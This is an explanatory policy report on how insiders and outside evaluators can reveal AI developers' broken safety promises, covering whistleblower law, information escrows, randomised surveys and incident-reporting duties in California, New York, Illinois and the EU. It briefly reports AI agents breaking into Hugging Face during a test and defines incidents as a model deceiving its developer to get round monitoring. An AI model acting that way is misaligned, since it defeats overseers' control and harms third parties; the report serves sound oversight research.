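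SB 53 intervenes earlier than the federal texts do, by forbidding developers to enter into contracts that prevent protected reports. It also requires them to remind covered employees of their rights, for example in writing every year. Under Grassley's bill, employees cannot waive their rights, so a company could not enforce a nondisclosure agreement against an employee after a protected report. But an employee who believes the contract she signed might never report. Gitau and colleagues therefore want to forbid agreements that discourage reports, as the Securities and Exchange Commission already does for reports of securities violations.

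Trade secret law also limits what employees may disclose. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, an employee is immune from liability if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity covers reports that a developer has breached its framework, because SB 53 makes that a violation, but not reports of a danger that breaks no law.

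California's general whistleblower law, as printed in the California Legislature's *2014 California Code* (2014), does not apply when an employer acts against someone for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. SB 53's section for covered employees contains no such exception. A safety researcher who gives documents to the Attorney General may therefore have better protection than a colleague from another team who hands over the same documents.

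### The gap for contracted evaluators

Evaluators may see evidence that a developer reported only its favourable results, designed a test to understate a model's abilities, or misled a regulator. Gitau and colleagues found that Grassley's bill does not protect evaluators from the developer. It covers an employer's employees and independent contractors, but a researcher at an evaluation organisation works for that organisation and is neither an employee nor a contractor of the developer.

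The House draft has the same problem. It defines an employer as someone who pays a covered individual for work, and METR accepts no payment for its evaluations. The draft might stop METR from dismissing a researcher who went to Congress, but METR would have little reason to dismiss one. The likelier threat is that the developer ends METR's access, but the draft forbids retaliation only in the terms of someone's employment or contract work.

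SB 53 offers evaluators little more protection. LawAI concludes that evaluators have no protection from retaliation, and a California Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections among the bill's amendments. A lawyer might still argue that the law covers an evaluator's staff, because it defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" without specifying whose employee.

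Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility. The narrow definition should at least produce well-informed reports because, as LawAI points out, the people responsible for critical safety incidents are probably the best placed to judge a risk. But this is also a good argument for covering contractors, because developers often hire them to attack models and test their safety.

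Congress has fixed similar gaps before. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Department of Labor's narrow reading of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later confirmed that the law also protects employees of a public company's contractors.

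Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system or safety information under a written agreement. The ban on retaliation would also apply to any organisation that can influence the person's work through a contract. A developer might then hesitate to invite evaluators in, fearing that ending a project would lead to a lawsuit. The law could reduce this risk by letting a developer end a project on a date fixed in advance. Apart from the risk of lawsuits, protecting evaluators who report to an authority would do little harm to an honest developer, since the authority can keep the developer's secrets.

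The EU directive comes closer to covering outside evaluators. It protects people who work under the supervision of a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, and it counts the early cancellation of a contract for services as retaliation. An unpaid evaluator like METR fits these categories less clearly, and letting a contract expire does not count as cancelling it early.

### One more party knows

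If the engineer reports the skipped test to California's Attorney General, the Attorney General also has the private signal, but the five buyers know no more than before. What they learn depends on what the Attorney General does next.

The Attorney General can sue a large developer for breaking its own framework. A lawsuit is normally public, so all five buyers would learn of it and could act together. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Suppose an insider's evidence contains a warning after 60% of breaches and 5% of compliant releases, as in the earlier examples, and the state imposes the maximum penalty after every warning. The penalty would then deter only breaches that saved the developer less than $550,000. To deter a breach that saved $30 million, the state would have to count it as at least 55 violations.

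The lawsuit matters more as a public signal. Suppose an insider learns of 90% of breaches and reports half of them, and the Attorney General sues over 60% of the reports and never sues an innocent developer. A lawsuit then follows 27% of breaches. If a lawsuit always leads to the buyers' $100 million boycott, the developer expects to lose about $27 million by skipping its tests. That is slightly less than the $30 million it saves, so it would skip them. If insiders reported 60% of the breaches they knew about, the expected loss would be about $32 million, and the developer would run its tests. A law that makes employees slightly more willing to report could change the outcome, but only if the authority acts publicly.

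If the engineer reports a danger that involves no violation of law, the Attorney General may have no grounds to sue. LawAI notes that the office has no clear mandate to intervene in such cases, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The Attorney General may pass the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies, but must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, public safety and national security.

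The California Legislature also exempted covered employees' reports from the state's Public Records Act, so journalists can't demand to see them. The exemption doesn't stop the Attorney General from discussing a report, but nothing requires the office to discuss one. From 2027 the office must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual summary of the reports, which may contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

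A summary like this could show that insiders are reporting problems without identifying which developer to punish. Suppose it reveals that exactly one of five equally trusted developers broke its framework. Each buyer would see a 20% chance that its own supplier was responsible. If buyers cut their spending on all five equally, the guilty developer would lose no more than the four honest ones, so the cuts would give it no more reason to keep its promises next time.

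Members of Congress have more freedom to publicise what they learn. Both federal texts allow reports to any member or committee, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in Congress. A senator could therefore name a developer at a hearing. It's less clear whether "a federal authority" in SB 53 includes an individual member of Congress, so a covered employee in California would be wise to ask a lawyer before reporting to one.

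The AI Office can do more on its own, because the AI Act lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million. Under the assumptions used for the Californian penalty, the maximum fine would deter breaches that saved the developer up to $165 million, even if no customer heard of them. Actual fines may be much lower.

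The AI Office must keep trade secrets confidential, but it has a reason not to ignore a report, because the directive lets the employee go public if the Office doesn't act in time. This may do little for an engineer in San Francisco, since her contract is under Californian law and a European court may have no power to give her job back.

Reporting inside the company can also leave a useful record. SB 53 requires a large developer to give monthly updates to an employee who uses its internal channel. Every quarter, it must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except those the employee has accused. Responders still learn nothing from this directly, but directors who received the report will find it harder to claim later that they didn't know.

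### The attempt to pass the federal bill

Grassley's bill has bipartisan support. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued in a statement released by the Office of Senator Coons (2025) that employees have "firsthand knowledge" of practices that could endanger the public. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), which does not report whether any senator objected.

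Days after the attempt, the public learned that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Grassley's bill might not have helped them even if it had been law, because the dispute was largely about their contact with outside researchers, who are not among the bill's permitted recipients.

The bill's remedies may also be too weak for people paid as much as AI researchers. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. An engineer who earned that much, half of it in shares, would lose $557,000 if she were unlawfully dismissed and spent a year out of work. If the bill's double back pay includes shares, she would receive about $1.1 million if she won, so she would break even on average with a 50% chance of winning. If it covers only her salary, she would receive $557,000 and would need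 to be certain of winning to break even. Other damages might make up the difference, but the law on unvested shares is unsettled, and one court has held that stock options are not wages.

Gitau and colleagues therefore want the bill to mention equity explicitly. They also propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for retaliation, and protection for employees whose visas depend on their employer. Without that protection, an engineer from abroad who reports a breach could lose her right to stay in the United States long before a court decides her case.

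The House draft could help some whistleblowers in California and hurt others. It would protect contractors and former employees, whom SB 53 does not clearly protect. But it would stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and it defines development to include deciding before release whether a model meets safety thresholds. California's general whistleblower law would survive because it applies to every industry. SB 53's protection for employees who report a danger that breaks no law might not survive, and section 113 does not clearly replace it.

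## How can an insider's report be believed without exposing the insider?

A whistleblower law can at best compensate an engineer after her employer has punished her. She would be safer if her employer never found out she had reported anything. But an anonymous report without documents is hard to believe, and the more she adds to make it convincing, the easier it is to work out who wrote it.

An authority that gets an insider's report can't tell whether it is true, mistaken or malicious. Suppose a developer breaks a safety promise on one release in ten, insiders report half of these breaches, and a confused or angry employee files a false report on 3% of compliant releases. About 65% of reports are then true. Intimidation makes reports both rarer and less credible. If fear of dismissal cuts honest reporting from half of all breaches to a tenth while the false reports continue, only 27% of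 reports are true. The false reports might continue because they come from people who are leaving anyway.

The authority can investigate a report without believing it. But if it investigates only when it gets a report, the developer can infer from any investigation that someone talked.

### Why an authority should not react only to reports

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, model this problem with an authority, a party that may misbehave and a potential whistleblower whose messages nobody can verify. Applied to a developer and one insider, the model works like this:

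1. The authority decides how often it will investigate after a report and how often it will investigate without one.
2. The developer decides whether to break its promise, and threatens to dismiss the insider if an investigation follows.
3. The insider sees what the developer did and chooses whether to report it. She can also lie.
4. The authority investigates or doesn't. The developer sees only that, and not what the insider said.

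If the authority investigates only after reports, the developer can prevent an investigation by threatening to dismiss any insider who reports. The insider stays silent, so the developer never has to carry out the threat. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that an authority whose investigations depend too closely on reports will stop receiving them.

Random investigations weaken the threat of retaliation because they also happen when nobody has reported. Suppose four people on a safety team know that the developer skipped a test. The developer thinks there is a 20% chance that one of them will report it and that all four are equally likely to, so it gives each a 5% chance of being the reporter. The authority investigates every report and also some releases that nobody has reported.

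| Share of unreported releases investigated | Chance that someone reported, once an investigation starts | Chance that a particular team member did |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 25% |
| 10% | 71% | 18% |
| 25% | 50% | 13% |
| 50% | 33% | 8% |

If the authority investigates a quarter of unreported releases, a developer that dismissed the whole team after every investigation would half the time be punishing four people who had reported nothing.

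Suppose a developer threatens to replace its team if it is investigated, which would cost $24 million. Skipping the test saves $30 million, and an investigation always uncovers the breach and leads five buyers to start a boycott that costs the developer $100 million. Without random investigations, the threat keeps everyone quiet and the developer keeps the $30 million. If a quarter of unreported releases are investigated at random, a developer that silences its team expects to lose $31 million, with $25 million from the boycott and $6 million from replacing staff. If it drops the threat, the chance of an investigation rises to 40% and it expects to lose $40 million. Both losses exceed the $30 million saved, so the developer does better to run the test.

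Most of the deterrence in this example comes from the random investigations, which an authority would need staff and legal power to carry out. Investigations prompted by a report must also look the same as the random ones. If inspectors normally ask for general documents but one day ask for the log of a particular biological test, the developer will know that somebody told the inspectors about it. Inspectors could avoid this by always asking for the records of every promised test.

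The model also explains why an authority should not take a small number of complaints as good news. Suppose one developer breaks its promise on 5% of releases and its staff report 60% of the breaches, while another breaks it on 30% of releases but has frightened its staff so much that they report only 5%. The first developer generates 3 reports per 100 releases and the second 1.5. An authority that ranked them by complaints would wrongly conclude that the second developer breaks its promise less often. If a new law made the second developer's staff less afraid to report, the resulting rise in complaints would look like worsening conduct.

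### Holding a report until someone confirms it

An information escrow is a trusted intermediary that holds a report and passes it on only if conditions set in advance are met. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, developed the idea mainly for reporting sexual harassment at universities. A student files a complaint against a professor with the escrow, which forwards it to the authorities only if at least one other person accuses the same professor.

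The depositor therefore knows that she won't be the only accuser. She doesn't know whether anyone has deposited a complaint before her, so she can't be copying an earlier one. Similar complaints therefore make each other more credible. The escrow also helps people who are unsure whether what they saw was wrong, because their complaint goes forward only if someone else objected too. Ayres and Unkovic suggest using escrows for corporate whistleblowing as well, including some that would release reports to newspapers.

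A simulation tested how an escrow, which holds a victim's complaint until another complaint matches it, would affect professors who harass between one and four students. It assumes that one victim in ten complains directly, and that a fifth of the others join in if they learn of a complaint. It also assumes that the escrow attracts 5% of the victims who would have complained directly and 15% of those who would not. Under these assumptions, the escrow raises the share of harassers who face an investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%. For professors with four victims, the share rises from 34.4% to 40.7%. For those with one victim, it falls from 10% to 9.5%, because a few victims who would have complained directly use the escrow instead, where no other complaint can match theirs.

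Nearly three-quarters of the escrowed complaints go unmatched if the escrow waits for two complaints, and 97% do if it waits for three. Ayres and Unkovic tried hundreds of other combinations and think a threshold of two is likely to work better than a higher one.

Ayres and Unkovic's numbers are guesses based on informal conversations with professors and students, and their simulation leaves out false complaints. An escrow can also do harm by attracting people who would otherwise have complained directly. In the simulation, it stops helping once somewhere between 25% and 30% of direct complainants switch to it. Ayres and Unkovic therefore want people to keep the right to complain directly, even after depositing a complaint in escrow.

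Several people on a safety team may know about misconduct, as several victims of a harasser may, but there may be very few of them. Suppose each person who knows about a breach has a 10% chance of reporting it directly. The table shows how likely each would have to be to use an escrow, if it were the only channel and needed two reports, for the authority to have the same chance of hearing about the breach.

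| People who know | Chance that at least one reports directly | Willingness to use the escrow that gives the same chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | No level is enough |
| 2 | 19% | 44% |
| 4 | 34% | 30% |
| 10 | 65% | 21% |

With four people, an escrow has to triple each person's willingness to report to match direct reporting. In return, its reports are more credible. If each of the four would file a false report on 1% of compliant releases, independently of the others, direct reporting produces at least one false report on 3.9% of them, while the escrow releases a pair of false reports on only 0.06%. Two friends with the same grudge could still coordinate false reports, and Ayres and Unkovic admit that collusion may be harder to detect in an escrow.

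An escrow does less to hide who reported. If a developer learns that one of four people reported, it suspects each with 25% probability, and if it learns that two did, the probability rises to 50%. Ayres and Unkovic worry that people will make false deposits to discover whether others have complained, and a manager at the developer could do this too. If the manager's fake report matched a real one, the escrow would release both. The escrow should therefore not tell depositors about a match, and the authority should not open an investigation immediately after one.

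A deposit also lets an AI researcher record what happened on the day it happened, with a date that the intermediary can confirm. If the developer dismisses her six months later and says that she invented the story out of resentment, the deposit shows that she told it before she had a reason to be resentful. Ayres and Unkovic note that such a deposit can be unfair to the accused, who may have to answer a detailed old record from memory. They suggest letting potential defendants make deposits as well. A developer could easily deposit a record of why it changed or cancelled a test.

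### When requiring several reports makes them less credible

A rule that requires several accusers also changes how offenders and witnesses behave. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) studies an employer who has two opportunities to commit an offence, each witnessed by a different employee. The two witnesses decide simultaneously whether to accuse the employer. Retaliation is worse if the accusation fails, and a witness may have private reasons to want or not want a conviction.

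The judge convicts if it is likely enough that the employer committed at least one of the two offences, without having to decide which. The punishment is severe. This sounds tough on offenders, but it leads to frequent offences:

1. Conviction takes two accusations. If one were ever enough, two would make conviction certain, and the severe punishment would deter every offence. The judge would then have no reason to believe any accusation.
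2. An employer who faces one accusation goes free, so committing one offence is fairly safe and committing two is not. The employer commits at most one.
3. A witness who sees an offence concludes that the other witness saw nothing and will probably not support her, so she hesitates to come forward. A witness who saw nothing thinks it more likely that the other saw something, which makes a false accusation less risky.

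Accusations depend so little on what the employer did that they become weak evidence of guilt, and the employer offends often. More witnesses make this worse. If the punishment is severe enough, the employer is convicted only when every witness accuses it, and the judge learns less from all their reports together than from the reports of fewer witnesses.

Pei and Strulovici find that if each accusation is judged on its own, reports become highly informative and offences become rare as the punishment grows. If an organisation has to pool accusations, a milder punishment can help, because one accusation may then be enough to convict. Fewer employers then offend, though those who do may offend more than once.

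When all four members of a team know about the same skipped test, each knows that the other three could confirm it, so Pei and Strulovici's problem doesn't arise in that form. It could arise if one engineer knew that the developer had cancelled a hacking test and an engineer on another team knew that it had left its model weights poorly protected. If the escrow released complaints once it held any two about the same developer, the developer could safely break one promise at a time, as long as only one person knew about each breach.

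Matching only reports about the same promise and release avoids this, but even fewer reports will then have a match. An authority should also be willing to act on a single report that it can check. Ayres and Unkovic warn that once an escrow exists, officials may take a lone complaint less seriously, which would in effect let every offender get away with one offence.

### Hiding true answers among false ones

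An authority could also ask every employee the same question and disguise the answers. In a randomised-response survey, each respondent privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails, so a "yes" incriminates nobody. But someone who is afraid of having a "yes" on file can answer "no" whatever the coin shows. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) shows that in theory this method is no better than asking directly.

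They propose "hard garbling", in which the survey itself changes a random share of the "no" answers to "yes". Because a recorded "yes" may originally have been a "no", employees who answered "yes" can deny it. This applies the principle of random investigation to a questionnaire. In their laboratory experiments, hard garbling worked better than direct questions. In Chassang and Zehnder's 2019 working paper, subjects did not at first behave as the theory predicts, but came to do so when they could learn from other people's results.

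Chassang then tested the method outside the laboratory. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed workers at a large Bangladeshi garment manufacturer by phone about their supervisors. The survey ran at two factories from September to November 2021, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Survey Design for Sensitive Information in Organizations*. The researchers randomly assigned workers to different combinations of hard garbling, a rapport-building conversation, and questions that left out identifying details such as the supervisor's name.

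When interviewers asked directly, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment, 1.8% sexual harassment and 9.9% threats. Hard garbling raised these rates to roughly 6%, 7% and 14%, increases of 290%, 271% and 45%. Building rapport and removing details that identified the worker's team did not increase reporting.

Deniability also protects people who make false accusations, so some of the extra reports it produces may be false. Garment workers describing a supervisor's behaviour are in a very different position from well-paid researchers who have signed confidentiality agreements. Still, direct questions probably miss a lot of misconduct when people fear their managers, and this probably applies to surveys of AI developers' staff too.

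Suppose an outside body asks 500 employees of one developer whether they saw it break a published safety commitment in the past year, and the software changes 20% of "no" answers to "yes". If 5% of the staff answer "yes", about 24% will have a "yes" on file. Anyone who knows the 20% rate can work backwards:

true share = (0.24 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 5%

A manager who got hold of the file and blamed everyone with a "yes" would be wrong about four times in five. This protection makes the result less precise. In this example, 25 employees really answered "yes", but the estimate would typically be off by about 11 in either direction. That is precise enough to distinguish a developer where 5% of staff have seen a breach from one where 15% have. If the outside body asked the same question at every large developer and published the results, customers and investors would see the same comparison.

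A masked survey can estimate how common broken promises are at a company, but it fails for a team of four. Even if nobody on the team had seen a breach, there is a 59% chance that a "yes" would be recorded for at least one member, so the survey can't show that a particular test was skipped.

### Protecting a very small team

California now requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, but an anonymous report can still expose its source if few people knew what it describes. If only four people knew that the company cancelled a certain test on a certain date, a report of the cancellation narrows the possible sources to those four. The Bangladeshi result is also discouraging, since removing identifying details from the survey did not make workers more willing to report.

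An internal channel also sends the report to the company it is about, and a developer may go to great lengths to identify the source. When OpenAI searched for the source of the Astra leak, its security staff asked researchers to unlock their personal phones. A developer could also tell fewer people about its next awkward decision, and if only one person knows, neither an escrow nor having many colleagues can protect her.

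Developers could make reporting routine by requiring everyone who worked on a release to fill in the same short questionnaire, with a question on whether the promised tests took place. Access logs would then show only that an employee had filled in the form, as all her colleagues had. An outside body would have to receive the answers, because a manager who read them could still identify an employee who answered "no".

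The insider also has less to prove if she can say where to look. If an engineer reports that the results folder for a test is empty, an investigator with access to the company's systems can check this without knowing who she is or trusting her. If she writes only that "the managers don't care about safety", the authority has to trust her.

Embedded evaluators could use an insider's tip without exposing the insider if they read the same records for every team, whether or not they have received a tip about it. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic seems to allow this. Apollo's terms at OpenAI make it harder, because a request for an attestation can reveal who talked. Apollo can check the records instead, but if it asks for them only after an interview, OpenAI can guess whose tip prompted the request.

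## When does a duty to report make a private finding public?

An insider's tip reaches an authority only if someone takes the risk of sending it. A reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell an authority or the public about specified kinds of events or findings. The person who knows no longer chooses whether to report, and a developer can hardly accuse an evaluator of disloyalty for obeying the law.

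A duty to report can require a developer to tell an authority about an incident, an outside evaluator to tell an authority about a finding, or someone to publish the information. Only publication gives the five buyers the same evidence at the same time.

### What developers must tell the authorities

California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report "critical safety incidents". New York's rules are in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the state's RAISE Act, and those of Illinois are in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315. The three states define an incident in almost the same words, as any of these events:

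1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

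Developers do not have to report a skipped safety test. A large developer that breaks its own published framework violates the law, but it does not have to report the violation. It also does not have to report stolen model weights if the theft has not yet hurt anyone.

The EU's rules are broader. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which include the death of one person and serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights. Signatories also assess at least once a year whether they have followed their own frameworks.

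| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Trigger | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident | A serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours, as in New York | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
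| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
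| Summary of incidents | Anonymised, yearly from 2027 | Anonymised, yearly from 2028 | Anonymised, yearly, the first by January 2029 | None required |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours, and the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York's ordinary deadline is also harder to put off than California's, because it starts to run once the facts support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A Californian developer could spend weeks deciding whether it has "discovered" an incident.

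In each state, the developer first decides whether an event fits the definition. The July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face shows how much discretion this gives the developer. None of the incidents that AI companies had disclosed by early November had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The attack would therefore probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls. It also happened during a test, though the test was of hacking rather than deception, so lawyers could argue either way. If a developer decides that an event is not an incident, the authority may never learn that the classification was in doubt.

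Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Officials could learn of dangers this way months before customers hear of a model. The states also exempt these summaries from public records requests.

The yearly summaries of incidents won't help buyers much. New York's first is due a year after the law takes effect, and by then developers may have replaced the model involved. Like California's summaries of whistleblower reports, the incident summaries won't name developers, so buyers won't know which developer to avoid unless the incident has already been in the news.

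Officials may pass individual reports to other parts of government. California and Illinois officials must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's office has more freedom, and it must consider sending reports to the state's Attorney General. It may also consider new rules on publication, including the publication of information after an incident. A short public statement naming the developer and the type of incident, due once the danger has passed, would give all five buyers information they could act on.

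### What developers must publish

Since January 2026 a large developer in California has had to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. New York and Illinois have copied this duty. Anyone can see when a report is missing, as with a voluntary promise to publish one with every release.

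The developer writes the report itself, but the California Legislature forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. A published claim gives an insider something specific to contradict. If a developer reports that it ran a test and an engineer knows it didn't, the Attorney General can sue over the statement as well as the skipped test.

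The three states let developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This requirement to describe redactions is less useful than METR's promise to flag those that matter to its conclusions, because a developer can call something a trade secret without saying whether it bears on a broken promise.

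### The Illinois audit

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts Illinois with California, New York and parts of the EU's AI Act, which rely largely on developers' own documents. From 2028 Illinois will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

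The auditor must have access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. It must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Since compliance includes following the framework, an auditor that finds the developer skipped a test should report the omission if it was material. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

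The Illinois audit requirement is the only one of the state duties that requires an outsider to check whether a developer kept its promises and requires the result to be made public. A developer would struggle to justify redacting the auditor's conclusion as a trade secret. Illinois will also publish a list of the large developers that have registered with the state, so the public will know which developers' audit reports to expect.

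The law has several weaknesses:

- The auditor reports to the developer, which then sends the state a redacted copy. Nothing in the law obliges the auditor to warn the state, even if it finds an urgent danger.
- The developer chooses and pays the auditor, which may hope for next year's contract.
- The developer may stop the auditor from taking notes or removing documents, and may require it to keep what it sees confidential.
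- The audit covers only the section on frameworks, published reports and internal risk summaries. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so the auditor does not have to check for unreported incidents.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the Act, a broader scope than the Act's text gives it.

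### California's rules for auditors

A July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required a similar audit every year from 2030, a start date meant to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. The enacted law dropped this requirement, though a developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess risks.

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. An earlier version of SB 813 defined a verification organisation as an auditor that a state agency had designated for its expertise. That version covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard"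 as well as audits of legal compliance.

These laws could make a good audit easier to recognise, but they don't restore the yearly audit that was cut from SB 53. AB 1405 may also keep findings private. In March 2026 the bill prohibited auditors from disclosing information without authorisation and had a state agency handle reports of auditor misconduct, according to AGORA's machine-generated summary, *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, which predates the final text. If the final law is similar, the state may receive more reports of auditor misconduct than of audit findings.

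None of the three states requires an outside evaluator to report a finding to an authority. Each lets any member of the public, including an evaluator, report a critical safety incident. But officials don't have to review such reports, and these provisions don't release the evaluator from its nondisclosure agreement.

### The bills in Congress

Anthropic's draft bill would impose a duty to report. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically review each large developer and its models. If they found an "imminent enumerated risk", they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment, according to CNA. Developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the outcome.

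According to Baker Botts, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. Only biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model would count, and the department would have to persuade a judge.

As reported, the evaluator's duty depends on how dangerous the model is. An evaluator that found a developer had skipped half its promised tests on a harmless model would have nothing urgent to report. The deadline also runs from the end of the assessment, which could tempt a developer to cut short one that was going badly. Counting the deadline from when the evaluator first has reason to believe there is a danger, as New York does for developers, would largely remove that temptation.

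The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill, has been before the House of Representatives since the summer. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. LawAI does not sell AI models, but Bullock's one-word comparison does not show which bill would make more information public.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a third proposal. It would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block unsafe releases. Developers could challenge a decision in court. The main dispute is over who would run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Klobuchar wants to require developers to work with government experts, which would give the government more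 private knowledge even if it published nothing.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce their bill the following week. They had not published a text by 14 September. On 5 November Baker Botts described Anthropic's bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress. As of December 2026, all three have little time left, because bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

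A federal law could also reduce what the public learns. Anthropic's bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, possibly including the Illinois audit requirement. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. If Congress replaced a published audit with a confidential report to the Commerce Department, the five buyers would know less, even though the government would know more.

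### Does a duty to disclose discourage testing?

The economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that a duty to disclose test results can stop firms from testing. Suppose that seven in ten models would pass a safety test, and that a release is worth $100 million to a developer if buyers know the model passed and $40 million if they know it failed. If buyers know that nobody has tested the model, they pay for the average, so the release is worth $82 million.

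Suppose the law requires a developer to publish every test result but doesn't require it to test. If a developer publishes nothing, others can infer that it hasn't tested, and it earns $82 million. If it tests, it has a 70% chance of earning $100 million and a 30% chance of earning $40 million. That also averages $82 million, but the developer must pay for the test. It therefore doesn't test, and nobody finds out whether the model is safe.

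Now suppose the law lets the developer decide whether to publish. Buyers can't tell whether a silent developer has tested, and if they assume that it has, they treat silence as a failed test. The release is then worth only $40 million to a silent developer, while one that tests can expect $82 million minus the cost of testing. So the developer will test if that costs less than $42 million. Buyers can infer the result even if the developer stays silent, whereas the duty to publish prevented the test.

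This depends on buyers assuming that every silent developer has tested. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell studied a more realistic case, in which some firms find it too expensive to learn about their products' risks. If developers' testing costs are spread evenly between nothing and $60 million, about a quarter of developers in the example would test under the voluntary rule. They would publish good results and stay silent about bad ones, and buyers couldn't tell them apart from developers that hadn't tested. Under a duty to publish, none would test. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, a duty reveals more of what firms know but can also discourage them from learning about risks.

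If the law required the test as well as its publication, a developer couldn't gain by remaining ignorant, and buyers would see every result. But officials would also have to specify a good test, or the developer would choose one it expected to pass. SB 53 does this only in part. It makes a large developer follow its framework and summarise the assessments it carries out under it, but the developer writes the framework. A company embarrassed by a test result can promise less next time, though it must publish any material change with its reasons within 30 days, so buyers can at least see that it has weakened its commitments.

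Incident reporting gives developers a similar reason not to look for problems, because a developer that monitors its AI agents closely will find more deception to report. The states reduce this problem by excluding deception that occurs during a test designed to provoke it, but officials then won't hear about even alarming results. A duty to monitor agents during ordinary use would help more, because it would also apply to careless developers.

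An evaluator's duty to report can also make developers and their staff less candid. Suppose an evaluator bound by confidentiality finds 60 of 100 serious flaws, and the authority hears about 12 of them. If a duty to report made staff so cautious that the evaluator found only 30, the authority would hear about all 30, but the developer would learn of half as many flaws from the evaluator. That loss matters because developers have fixed problems that evaluators found in private. A law can limit the loss by guaranteeing access, as Illinois does for auditors, but it can't force engineers to volunteer their suspicions.

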